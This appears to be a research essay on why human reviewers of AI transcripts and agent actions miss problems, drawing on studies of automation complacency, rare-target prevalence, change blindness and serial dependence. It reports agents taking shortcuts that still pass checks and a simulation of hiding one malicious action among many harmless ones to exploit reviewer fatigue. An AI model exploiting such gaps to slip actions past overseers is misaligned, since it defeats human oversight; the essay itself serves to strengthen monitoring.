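The testers who had seen 50 prompts had worked longer and had also watched the agent propose 50 harmless commands. Either could have made them less careful. Researchers call the second effect automation complacency, in which people check a system less because it has been reliable.

Fatigue grows with time on a task and should ease with rest. Complacency depends on the system's record, so a reviewer can return from a week's holiday rested but just as trusting as before. An experiment could separate the two by giving half the testers a long break after the fiftieth prompt. Those testers should block more dangerous commands afterwards if fatigue caused the fall, but the break should make little difference if they had learned to trust the agent.

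Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of studies, many of them from aviation, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. They connect it with automation bias, in which people miss a problem because a decision aid didn't flag it, or act on the aid's wrong advice. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

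A transcript reviewer has fewer competing tasks than a pilot, which should help. But when an AI grader scores each transcript first, the reviewer is also using a decision aid and has a reason to skim transcripts with clean scores.

#### Recruiters with better and worse advice

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people try less. He hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had measured the applicants' skills, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI advice. Others had advice that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and he told them how accurate it was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged the other 32 without feedback.

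Recruiters with the 85% adviser spent less time on each application than those with the 75% adviser, and followed the advice more often. They were also slightly less accurate, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, not for the decisions alone. More experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones when the advice was worse, but did worse when it was better.

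Tiredness doesn't explain these results well. Accuracy hardly differed between the first 16 scored applications and the last 16, although recruiters worked faster in the second half. Both groups did the same job for about an hour, so the difference in effort seems to come from what they believed about the adviser.

Collins (2024), in the critique *Human-AI collaboration*, reads the paper's tables as showing that recruiters made the right decision about 72% of the time with no AI, 75% with the worse adviser and 74% with the better one. The better adviser would have scored 85% by itself, so the recruiters made its results worse by overruling it, and more effort of the same kind might not have helped. Collins also notes that the instructions described one tool as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well", so the wording may have mattered more than the percentages. He doubts that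 the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more confident that the differences in time and effort would. That seems fair, and it leaves intact the finding that matters most here, that people put less work into checking advice they believe to be good.

#### After a visible failure

If people become complacent because an AI has a good record, a visible failure should interrupt their complacency. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). One said they checked an AI tool's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it".

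The researchers then had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it contained a silent defect, which the checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They fixed 12 of 24 when the silent defect came straight after a task whose checks failed, and one of 11 when one task with correct code came in between.

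This looks like trust returning after a single success, but only six people contributed to the second figure. Participants also did about equally well overall on silent defects before (39%) and after (40%) the visible failure. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it would be unwise to assume that an incident at a company keeps its transcript reviewers alert for long.

### What people check

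Participants in the same experiment missed defects even when they actively checked the agent's work. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the compulsory checks, such as trying an example or asking the agent to look again. They examined a risk relevant to the task in 40 cases and produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in 35, but they recognised the defect in only 30.

One task shows why effort wasn't enough. The agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor a sensible test of cancelled charges would reveal this. A participant could find the mistake by reading the code closely, or by trying a charge with an equal refund and noticing that the balance wasn't zero.

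Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had fixed a silent defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers whether they are sure would therefore reveal few of their misses. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

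Knowing Python seemed to help. Beginners fixed about 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, whereas experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after seeing their results. They checked about as often as before, but were better at recognising a defect when they saw the evidence. Practice may explain part of this improvement. The defects also varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

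Interviews suggest that professionals take similar shortcuts in their own work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 who used coding agents at least weekly. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked and did most of their checking afterwards. Instead of reading the code, many looked at the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed summaries. They tended to trust the agent when it used a tool or language they didn't know. One developer had released a feature written in a language they hadn't known a month earlier.

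The exceptions included a developer on a large existing system who read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that person to know exactly how the code worked. Others let agents work freely on prototypes that nobody would depend on. So the developers adjusted their effort to the stakes, which is sensible as long as they judge the stakes correctly. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers. The study also relied on interviews, which record what people say they do, so it can't show how many errors these habits let through.

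Passi and Singh describe an error that a check of the result would have missed. Researchers in a computational biology laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then combine them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. The researchers found the mistake only when they went through the agent's procedure.

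This kind of error is a serious problem for someone watching for model drift. An agent could start taking more shortcuts while its answers stay acceptable. The evidence would be in the middle of the transcript, which busy people skip, so a reviewer who reads only the plan and the result would see no change.

### Models of limited attention

The results so far come from studies of people. Economists and computer scientists have also modelled how overseers might behave, but the results of those models depend on the modellers' assumptions.

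Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school argue that keeping people vigilant becomes more expensive as AI errors become rarer. According to the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, they conclude that a company might rationally delay using a better AI system, use it without oversight and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. They see more promise in systems that are predictably good at some tasks and bad at others, since people would then know which tasks to check.

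The reasoning is easiest to follow with the set-up in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which extends their argument. An AI system makes an error with probability p. A worker who makes an effort catches a share q of those errors, and a worker who makes none just submits the AI's output. Suppose the employer pays a bonus b whenever the final answer is correct, and checking costs the worker effort worth k. Checking raises the chance of the bonus by p × q, so it is worth the trouble only if

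b × p × q ≥ k

If checking an item takes $2 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors, a bonus for correct items has to be at least $25 to make checking worthwhile when the AI is wrong one time in ten, $250 at one in 100, and $2,500 at one in 1,000. The employer would also pay that bonus for almost every item, including to workers who never checked anything. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI improves. A related model, in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), adds workers who misjudge how capable the AI is, which also changes how hard they try.

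Transcript reviewers fit this model only loosely. Their employers usually can't pay for accuracy, because nobody knows which problems the reviewers missed. People also don't work only for bonuses. The Norwegian radiologists flagged more than 80% of the cancers that either reader found, although fewer than one woman in 100 had cancer. The model gives good reason to doubt that people will stay careful merely because it is their job, but it doesn't show that they can't.

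#### Sending people more cases

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who tires. An AI model scored 125 actions by a coding agent for risk, and every action that scored above a threshold went to the reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one fell by two percentage points with each further case, until it reached 20%. Turan then varied the threshold to see how many dangerous actions got through.

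| Cases before the reviewer tires | Share of actions sent at the best setting | Dangerous actions missed at the best setting | Dangerous actions missed if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer everything was always worse than sending about two-thirds. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the policy sent most routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions.

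These simulations involved no human reviewers, and the pattern follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan says. In June 2026 he knew of no measured curve for people reviewing agents' actions. The two rates Anthropic published that August are a first rough check. They support the assumption that detection falls as the number of cases grows, but the real testers were far from perfect at the start, with an early detection rate of 17% that was already below the simulated reviewer's lowest level.

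Even so, those rates are enough to produce the effect. Suppose a person reviews the 40 most suspicious commands of the day, ten of which are dangerous, and catches 17% of dangers among the first 50 commands and 5% after that. On average, this person will catch 1.7 of the ten. If 160 less suspicious commands, two of them dangerous, are shuffled in with the 40, the average falls to just under one of 12. Putting the most suspicious commands first would avoid the loss, because the person would review them before the catch rate drops.

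A team measuring drift also needs a random sample, which it could keep separate from the suspicious cases. Both sets would have to be small enough for the team to read properly.

### Change over days and weeks

None of these studies followed people reviewing transcripts over days or weeks while an AI system's behaviour gradually changed. Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked for about an hour, and Anthropic's testers each completed one session. Dissanayake and colleagues call for longer studies of how oversight changes as people grow familiar with an agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents gradually weakens the skills that oversight needs, but it draws on earlier research into automation and AI use and presents no new measurements.

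The closest thing to evidence about changes over weeks comes from Claude Code's settings. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It could have grown because existing users relaxed their standards as they came to trust the agent, or because newer users were more permissive from the start, and the overall percentage isn't enough to tell which.

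## How rare problems move the line between acceptable and unacceptable

Most transcripts in a review queue contain no problem, and the share that contain one (the prevalence) changes as developers update the AI system. Prevalence also affects how people judge each item. In some experiments, people become less willing to report something as it gets rarer, and in others they become more willing. The direction depends largely on whether they get feedback on their mistakes.

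### Missing rare targets

In visual search experiments, people look through a picture for a target, such as a gun in an X-ray of a suitcase. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Miss rates of about 10% can climb to 30% or 40% just because targets are rare, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which about half the pictures contained a target with one in which few did, usually 2% to 5%.

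Rarity made people's criterion stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, and had no consistent effect on d′. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons, so the true average may be lower, though the direction is hardly in doubt.

People who rarely find a target when searching demand more evidence before calling an item a target, and they give up sooner when they haven't found one. Similarly, a transcript reviewer might excuse a doubtful reply, or stop reading closely a third of the way through an agent's record. Giving up early is probably the greater risk in a long transcript, although these experiments used pictures that people can search in seconds.

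#### Security staff and fake IDs

Experience with a task doesn't seem to prevent the effect. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, asked people whether a face matched the photograph on an identity document. Each person judged 100 pairs, and in 10%, 50% or 90% of them the document was a fake showing somebody else. The photographs were taken six months to five years apart, so even an honest holder could look rather different from the one on the document.

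The three experiments had 78, 704 and 1,462 participants. The two larger ones used a short video of the face and compared untrained people with police, border officers, security guards and bar staff who check IDs. The professionals accepted rare fakes about as often as untrained people did. Years of experience and days of training did not predict who would catch the fakes.

Professionals who used digital aids at work wrongly accepted fakes about 12 percentage points more often than those who didn't. The aids ranged from tools that check watermarks to software that compares faces with a database. Since the researchers didn't assign the aids, we can't tell whether using them had weakened people's own checking.

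Participants were also worse at telling fake IDs from real ones when 10% were fake than when half were, so a stricter criterion may not explain every miss. Feedback on each answer did not reliably help, and participants' criterion shifted more with prevalence when they received it. The professionals came from an online panel and were not checking IDs at a real checkpoint, but the results give no reason to expect that a year of reading transcripts would protect someone from the effects of low prevalence.

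### Widening the category

In 2018, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues reported the opposite effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. Twenty-one students each saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each dot was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6%, where it stayed from the 351st dot onwards.

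By the end, students in the second group were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Judgements in the first group hardly changed. The researchers use the term prevalence-induced concept change for this tendency to widen a category as examples of it become rare.

The same pattern appeared when 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As the share of faces from the threatening half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, students began to see a threat in faces they had previously judged harmless.

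In the experiment closest to transcript review, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals for scientific studies, which averaged 25 words. Other people had rated the proposals beforehand, so the researchers knew which ones most people found unethical. In one group, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and the students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and call it a remedy for itching. Like transcript reviewers, the students read at their own pace and judged whether proposals broke a norm, rather than judging colour.

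#### Warnings and payment

Levari and colleagues tried several ways of stopping the shift, all in experiments with dots. In one experiment, they told students in advance that blue dots would become less common, but the students still widened their category of blue.

Another experiment divided 91 students into four groups. Blue dots stayed equally common in one group and became rare in the other three. Of those three, one got no special instructions, one was told to judge a dot the same way if it came up again, and one got that instruction plus the chance of a $10 bonus for the five most consistent people. All three widened what they counted as blue. By the researchers' statistical measure, the shift was about 30% smaller with the bonus than with no instructions, but about 27% larger with the instruction alone. The groups were too small to conclude that asking for consistency backfires, but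 asking clearly didn't prevent the shift.

A sudden drop in blue dots produced about the same shift as a gradual one. When the researchers raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, students became less likely to call a dot blue. This result is a concern if an AI system is getting worse, because it suggests that people may narrow their idea of a problem as problems become common.

### Why feedback changes the direction

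Levari and Jeremy Wolfe, whose experiments had established much of the evidence on rare targets in search, later worked together on the conflict. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) analysed the answers of 51 people who did the dot task twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without. Each time, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 of 600 dots.

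After the drop, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback and more if they didn't. Their ability to tell the colours apart barely changed. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy, gave similar results, except that people who had already done the task with feedback didn't widen the category afterwards.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep their behaviour steady by monitoring their errors when they get feedback. Without feedback, they can monitor only how often they say yes.

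The hypothetical reviewer from earlier catches 80% of problems and wrongly flags 10% of harmless transcripts. If half of 1,000 transcripts contain a problem, the reviewer misses 100 problems and raises 50 false alarms. If that share falls to 2%, the reviewer misses four problems and raises 98 false alarms. A reviewer who is told about every error will now hear almost entirely about false alarms, and will probably flag less. A reviewer who gets no feedback will notice only that their flags have fallen from 450 to 114, and may suspect that they are missing problems and so flag more borderline cases.

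This explanation fits the reversal well but doesn't easily account for the students who knew that blue dots would become rarer. They could expect to say yes less often, so they should have had no reason to compensate. Perhaps they underestimated the drop, since the warning gave no figures.

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) discusses another explanation, range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge an item by where it falls among the items they have seen recently. Once clear cases become scarce, a borderline case ranks among the worst recent items. Levari tested this in 2022 by making the remaining rare items more extreme as they became scarcer, and people widened the category less or not at all. If the theory holds for transcripts, reviewers who still see an occasional appalling conversation should be less inclined to flag mild flattery than reviewers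 who see only polite conversations.

### Does the widening always happen?

Widening occurs less reliably than the low-prevalence effect. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, conclude from earlier work that widening occurs most reliably when people get no feedback, don't know how common the target is, and have no clear standard for what counts as a target.

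Their own experiment used a task with a somewhat clearer standard. Twenty-five novices and 21 medical professionals looked for blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. When the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became stricter if they had feedback, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed reliably. Caruso and colleagues describe a similar pattern in other search tasks, where removing feedback weakens the low-prevalence effect but doesn't usually reverse it.

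People can also become stricter about what they count as a target without feedback, if they know that targets are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for blast cells after learning what share to expect. When that share was 10% and they got no feedback during the main task, the students missed 51.1% of the blast cells on average. Taking the majority verdict of seven people raised the miss rate further.

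People have also widened a category when judging other short texts. Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, had 138 students read 240 statements about a person's behaviour and say whether each indicated mental illness. As clear cases fell from a third of the statements to about 4%, students became more likely to see illness in the rest. The effect was small, and the researchers calculated that their experiment had only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the experiment needs repeating.

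Albrecht and Spektor question whether widening is universal, partly because of experiments on body size. They report that it occurs in judgements of women's bodies but not men's, and suggest that social expectations play a part. The contrast seems less sharp in the study of young men they cite, which, according to its title, found an effect for muscular bodies but not thin ones. That result still suggests that what people care about affects where the line moves.

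They also trained a small neural network to sort items into two categories and then made one category rare. The network shifted toward the common category and recognised only 61% of the rare items. Its training rewarded accuracy, and guessing the common category is usually correct, so people who widen the rare category are probably not just maximising accuracy. The network is too simple to show how an AI grader would behave.

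### What to expect from transcript reviewers

Reviewers get little feedback, because nobody knows which transcripts they wrongly passed. They also often lack a clear standard, as shown by the poor agreement among the people who graded ChatGPT's advice. Both conditions favour widening what counts as a problem. Reviewers usually know that problems are uncommon, which favours a stricter criterion for flagging one, but they don't know whether problems have become rarer this month.

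When a fault is a matter of degree, as sycophancy is, reviewers will most likely flag milder examples as the model improves. The flag rate then understates the improvement, and people may think the problem is as bad as before when most of it has gone. Faults such as deleting a database leave much less room for interpretation, and the bigger danger there is that reviewers stop looking carefully because they so rarely find one.

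A team could reverse the effect by accident. If a supervisor starts rechecking only flagged transcripts and tells reviewers which flags were mistaken, the reviewers will hear about their false alarms but never about their misses. They will then probably flag less, and the AI will appear to improve on the chart because of the supervisor's feedback. The choice of cases for feedback matters too. Epping and colleagues found that people labelling images missed fewer blast cells when 50% of the images with feedback contained one than when 20% did, although the cells were equally common in the images without feedback.

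Changing how transcripts are chosen for review could have a similar effect. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) gives the example of breast screening, where perhaps 0.5% of images show cancer, but the rate is much higher for a radiologist who receives only images already flagged as suspicious. An AI grader that picks out suspicious transcripts also raises the share of problems that reviewers see. If a team then switches to random samples, that share falls, and the reviewers' standard may shift with it even though the AI system hasn't changed.

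How far the standard would move is uncertain. Most of these experiments cut prevalence by 30 percentage points or more within a single session, whereas problems in a review queue might fall from 4% to 2% over several months. Caruso and colleagues found that bigger differences in prevalence produced bigger shifts. Extending their trend to a two-point difference gives a shift of only about a tenth of a standard deviation, though they had no data on differences that small. Some faults do change on the scale of the experiments, as delusional content did between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

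### What a flag rate can hide

Even a slight shift in the reviewer's standard can hide a large change in the AI system, because most flags in a queue with few problems are false alarms. If p is the prevalence, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

flag rate = p × H + (1 − p) × F

At a prevalence of 2%, the false-alarm rate counts 49 times as much as the hit rate. The table applies the formula to the hypothetical reviewer, whose d′ is the same in every row.

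| Prevalence | Reviewer's standard | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Real problems flagged per 1,000 | Harmless transcripts flagged per 1,000 | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Original | 80% | 10% | 16 | 98 | 11.4% |
| 4% | Original | 80% | 10% | 32 | 96 | 12.8% |
| 2% | Slightly readier to flag | 82% | 11.4% | 16 | 112 | 12.8% |
| 4% | Much more reluctant to flag | 66% | 4.4% | 26 | 42 | 6.9% |

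If the reviewer's standard stays fixed, doubling the problems from 2% to 4% raises the flag rate only from 11.4% to 12.8%. A developer who then halves the problems should see the flag rate fall back to 11.4%. But if the reviewer starts to flag slightly milder faults, so that false alarms rise from 10% to 11.4%, the flag rate stays at 12.8% and the chart shows no improvement. This requires the criterion to fall by only about 0.08, half as much as it rose among the Norwegian radiologists.

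The opposite case, in the table's last row, is more dangerous. If problems double and the reviewer grows more tolerant, as the students did when blue dots became common, the flag rate can drop from 11.4% to 6.9%. Nobody has measured how far reviewers' standards would move in this situation, so a shift this large is an assumption. With the same shift in reverse, problems halve and the reviewer grows stricter, so the flag rate rises by two-thirds.

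Rechecking the flags would help in this example, because confirmed problems rise from 16 to 26 per 1,000. That rise still understates the deterioration, and confirmed problems would have fallen if the hit rate had dropped below 40%. The person rechecking also has to apply the old standard, because someone who has got used to the same transcripts may dismiss some of the 26 as normal. A raw flag rate can't show whether a model has drifted for better or worse unless the team also knows how its reviewers' standard has moved.

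## Why slow changes escape attentive observers

Experiments on vision give reason to doubt that reviewers without a reliable flag rate would notice that an AI system's behaviour has changed. People often miss large changes in a picture right in front of them, even when they are paying attention and know that something may change.

### Changes hidden by an interruption

Psychologists call this failure change blindness. In most experiments, the change happens during a brief interruption. For example, researchers show a photograph, blank the screen for about a tenth of a second, and then show an altered version. In a demonstration outside the laboratory, experimenters secretly replaced the person a participant was talking to, and many participants carried on without noticing.

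When nothing interrupts the view, a sudden change produces a visible jump that draws the eye. A blank screen between the two pictures hides the jump, so the observer has to remember the earlier picture and compare it with the new one. The observer may miss the change because they never stored the detail, or because the new picture replaced it in memory. People can also remember both versions and still miss the change because they never compare them.

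Limited peripheral vision may explain part of the difficulty. In *Demystifying visual awareness*, Rosenholtz (2020) argues that people miss many changes because they see poorly away from the centre of gaze, especially in cluttered scenes. Rosenholtz's group found that the changes people took longest to find were also the ones they had to look at most directly to see, even when they knew where to look. This part of the explanation has no obvious counterpart in transcript review, because readers look directly at the lines they read.

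### Changes in full view

If people miss changes because a blank screen hides the jump, they should notice them when nothing interrupts the view. *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) tested this with photographs that dissolved into altered versions over 12 seconds. Participants knew that every film contained a change and had to click on it at the end. A second group saw the two versions separated by a quarter-second blank. A third group saw only one version and guessed what might change.

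| Type of change | Found when instant | Found across a blank | Found when gradual | Guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object appears or disappears | 97% | 57% | 64% | 16% |
| An object changes colour | 92% | 41% | 31% | 20% |

People found gradual colour changes less often than colour changes hidden by a blank, and not much more often than other people guessed them. The difference between the blank and gradual conditions was barely statistically significant, with only 12 people in each group. For objects, the difference could easily be chance. Gradual object changes may also have been easier to find than gradual colour changes, because a half-faded chimney looks odd in a photograph, while every shade between two colours looks normal.

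Simons and colleagues suggest that people who expect an interruption study the first picture because they know they will have to remember it, while people watching an uninterrupted film don't bother because they expect any change to catch their eye. The researchers call this explanation speculative, but one participant in a pilot study seemed to reach the same conclusion. She began studying the opening picture and then shutting her eyes until the end of the film.

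Later experiments used larger groups and found even lower detection rates. Frey, Koenig and colleagues made 20-second cartoon videos for *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* (2024). In each video, something large and central, such as a car, changed colour over 16 seconds, and there were also up to three quick changes, each lasting a second. The researchers told participants to look for changes and afterwards asked them to describe any they had seen. Of 923 people who each watched one video, 12% reported the slow change. Participants reported 44% of the quick changes, so most people were presumably trying to spot them.

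In three videos that went from yellow to orange, none of 50 people reported the slow change, but nearly 80% of another 32 people reported the same change when it happened quickly, so the colours were different enough to tell apart. The videos with the slow change also contained quick changes, but these don't seem to have distracted people from the slow one. When Frey and colleagues removed them and showed 58 people three videos each, participants still noticed only four of the 174 slow changes.

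### What people remember of the earlier state

*Memory representations during slow change blindness* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up experiment on what people remembered. The researchers covered the picture as soon as the video ended, then uncovered it with the object in a particular colour. Participants said whether this was the colour they had seen just before the cover appeared. Some participants saw a plain grey cover, which leaves brief visual memories intact, while others saw a busy cartoon, which disrupts them.

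People accepted the object's final colour more often than its starting colour after the grey cover, but accepted both about equally often after the cartoon. They were much less likely to accept a colour from the other side of the colour wheel after the cartoon. When the researchers then asked 417 people what had changed during the video, 96.6% gave no sign that they had noticed the slow change, even though they had just answered a question about that object.

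So people had a precise memory that lasted only moments and a more durable one that was too coarse to distinguish the starting colour from the final one. In a further test, the object's colour never changed, and after the cartoon cover people accepted a similar colour they had never seen about as often as the real one. Frey and colleagues conclude that comparing the two memories might not have revealed the change. If so, prompting people to think back will help little when they remember the earlier state only vaguely.

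The researchers predict that people will notice a slow change once it is big enough for the coarse memory to register. In their earlier videos, about a quarter of viewers noticed an object change from blue to yellow, which are far apart on the colour wheel. This fits the prediction, but the colour also changed faster in those videos, which could explain the result equally well.

### The couch that changed colour

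As well as forgetting what they saw earlier, people can misjudge what is in front of them. Their judgement of an object tends to shift toward similar things they saw shortly before, an effect called serial dependence. This could hide a slow change by making each moment look slightly more like the last than it is.

Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, studied how people judge a slowly changing colour. Participants watched a cartoon couch whose hue moved around the colour wheel by 1.5 degrees a second for a random period of up to 40 seconds, so it could cover at most 60 of the wheel's 360 degrees. They knew they would have to report the couch's colour but not that it could change. When the couch disappeared, they picked its final colour from a wheel. Each person answered only once, so no earlier question could alert them to the change. Because the 
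change lasted a different length of time for each person, their combined answers show how judgements develop as the colour changes.

Among the 197 people analysed, the reported colour changed by an average of 0.684 degrees for each degree of real change in the couch's colour. Perfect judgement would have given 1 degree. On the fitted line, reports were about 10 degrees behind when the couch's colour had changed by 20 degrees, and about 23 degrees behind when it had changed by 60. People who watched for the full 40 seconds typically chose a colour that the couch had shown about 13 seconds earlier.

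In the next experiment, the couch stayed on the screen while the question appeared, and it stopped changing for the last two seconds. Frey and Whitney asked for the colour of "THIS couch" to discourage people from reporting an earlier colour. Reports fell even further behind, with a slope of 0.346, but the two slopes aren't directly comparable because this couch moved through a different range of colours. The researchers then asked whether people had noticed any change in the couch's colour, and 155 of 198 (78.3%) said no. Among those 155, the reported colour hardly depended on how far the couch had changed. The 43 who had noticed gave reports much closer to the true colour, with a slope of 0.770.

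#### Lag, averaging and the boat

Perhaps people see accurately but a fixed number of seconds late. Frey and Whitney reject this because a fixed lag should produce a constant error, whereas the error grew. Their argument is not quite conclusive, because a lag of 15 seconds, for example, would also make the error grow for the first 15 seconds, since nobody can report a colour from before the couch appeared.

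People might also report the average of everything they saw. Because the hue changed at a steady rate, a plain average would give a slope of 0.5, which lies between the slopes in the two experiments. The researchers rule out averaging mainly because the second experiment asked about a couch that was still in view.

The study's strongest evidence comes from a third experiment, in which the couch suddenly turned into a boat of the same colour just as the question appeared. Earlier research had found that serial dependence weakens when one object replaces another. The 185 people who judged the boat's colour were off by an average of 5.6 degrees, compared with 18.1 in the second experiment, and the slope of 0.841 was not reliably different from 1. A general habit of answering with an earlier colour should have affected answers about the boat as well. However, the sudden swap may also have made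 people look afresh, which would improve their answers whatever had caused the earlier errors.

The researchers argue that people missed the change because they were attending to the couch, since other studies have found stronger serial dependence with more attention. They didn't vary attention themselves, so this is an inference. Twelve students who made repeated judgements in the laboratory still showed the bias, choosing colours from earlier in the sequence even though they knew the couch could change.

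### Faces and X-rays

The pull toward the recent past also affects more complex judgements. In *Illusion of visual stability through active perceptual serial dependence* (Manassi and Whitney, 2022), people who saw only a still photograph of a face judged it to be 25.5 years old on average. Others, who first watched a 30-second film of a younger face gradually ageing into that one, judged the same face to be 20.2. When the film ran backwards, people overestimated the age of the young face at the end, judging it to be 18.4 instead of 13.

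The pull persisted when Manassi and Whitney left a 15-second gap between film and photograph. It was stronger when they added visual noise, and weaker when the face aged in a few distinct steps. If something similar happens in reading, it should matter most for ambiguous transcripts and gradual changes.

Expertise doesn't seem to stop earlier images from biasing people's judgments of later ones. Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021), in *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, showed 13 radiologists a blurred artificial shape on a section of mammogram for half a second, then asked them to adjust another shape to match it. Their answers shifted toward the shape in the previous image by about 13% of the difference between the two shapes, and students' answers shifted by about the same amount. The shape two images back also had some influence, so the effect lasted roughly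 5 to 10 seconds.

Manassi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown this happens when radiologists read real mammograms. They also point out that longer viewing can have the opposite effect. After looking at images of fatty breast tissue for a while, people judged an intermediate image to be denser than they otherwise would have.

### Essays and other texts

Exam marking is much closer to transcript review. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) analysed five days of marking in a Chinese school-leaving examination, in which 88 raters gave 146,727 scores to 67,500 short English essays. A computer distributed the essays at random, so good essays should not have been more likely to follow other good ones. The researchers also accounted for each student's scores on other parts of the test.

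Raters gave higher scores when more of their previous nine scores had been high, a pattern in the same direction as in the couch experiment. This pattern was weaker among more experienced raters. But the analysis used the raters' previous scores, not the actual quality of those essays, so a rater who was in a generous mood for an hour could produce the same pattern even if one essay had no influence on the score of the next.

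Other studies of marking found the opposite, known as a contrast effect. In an early experiment that Zhao and colleagues describe, students gave the same mediocre essays higher scores after reading poor essays than after reading good ones. Zhao and colleagues note that contrast appeared mostly in experiments with untrained raters who marked few essays, though a study of ratings in a US medical licensing examination also found it.

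People who label text for AI research show both effects. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found in three datasets that a low-quality item could push the next score up or down. One person who worked on the dataset described in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed a contrast effect, in which they tended to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row. This is only one person's impression, but it concerns a judgement of tone, which judging sycophancy also requires.

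Runs of similar marks don't prove that reviewers are biased, because a conversation that turns malicious may stay that way for several turns. In the conversations analysed in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026), labels for malicious content on neighbouring turns had a typical correlation of 0.35.

### How much carries over to transcripts

A couch is a single object that stays in view for less than a minute, whereas reviewers read separate texts on different subjects, with nights and weekends in between. In this respect their work is closer to the older experiments with a blank screen. If a developer updates a model overnight, reviewers never see the moment of change and have to rely on memory. People don't always miss such changes, though. ChatGPT's users noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days, but that change was large and there were a great many users.

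Weak memory for the earlier state is the part of the explanation most likely to apply to monitoring AI behaviour. If people can't distinguish two shades of orange from memory after a few seconds, they probably can't recall exactly how flattering a chatbot was months earlier. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments tested memory for colour, not language. A reviewer might remember only that the system was friendly and a little flattering, which would be equally true before and after a modest rise in sycophancy.

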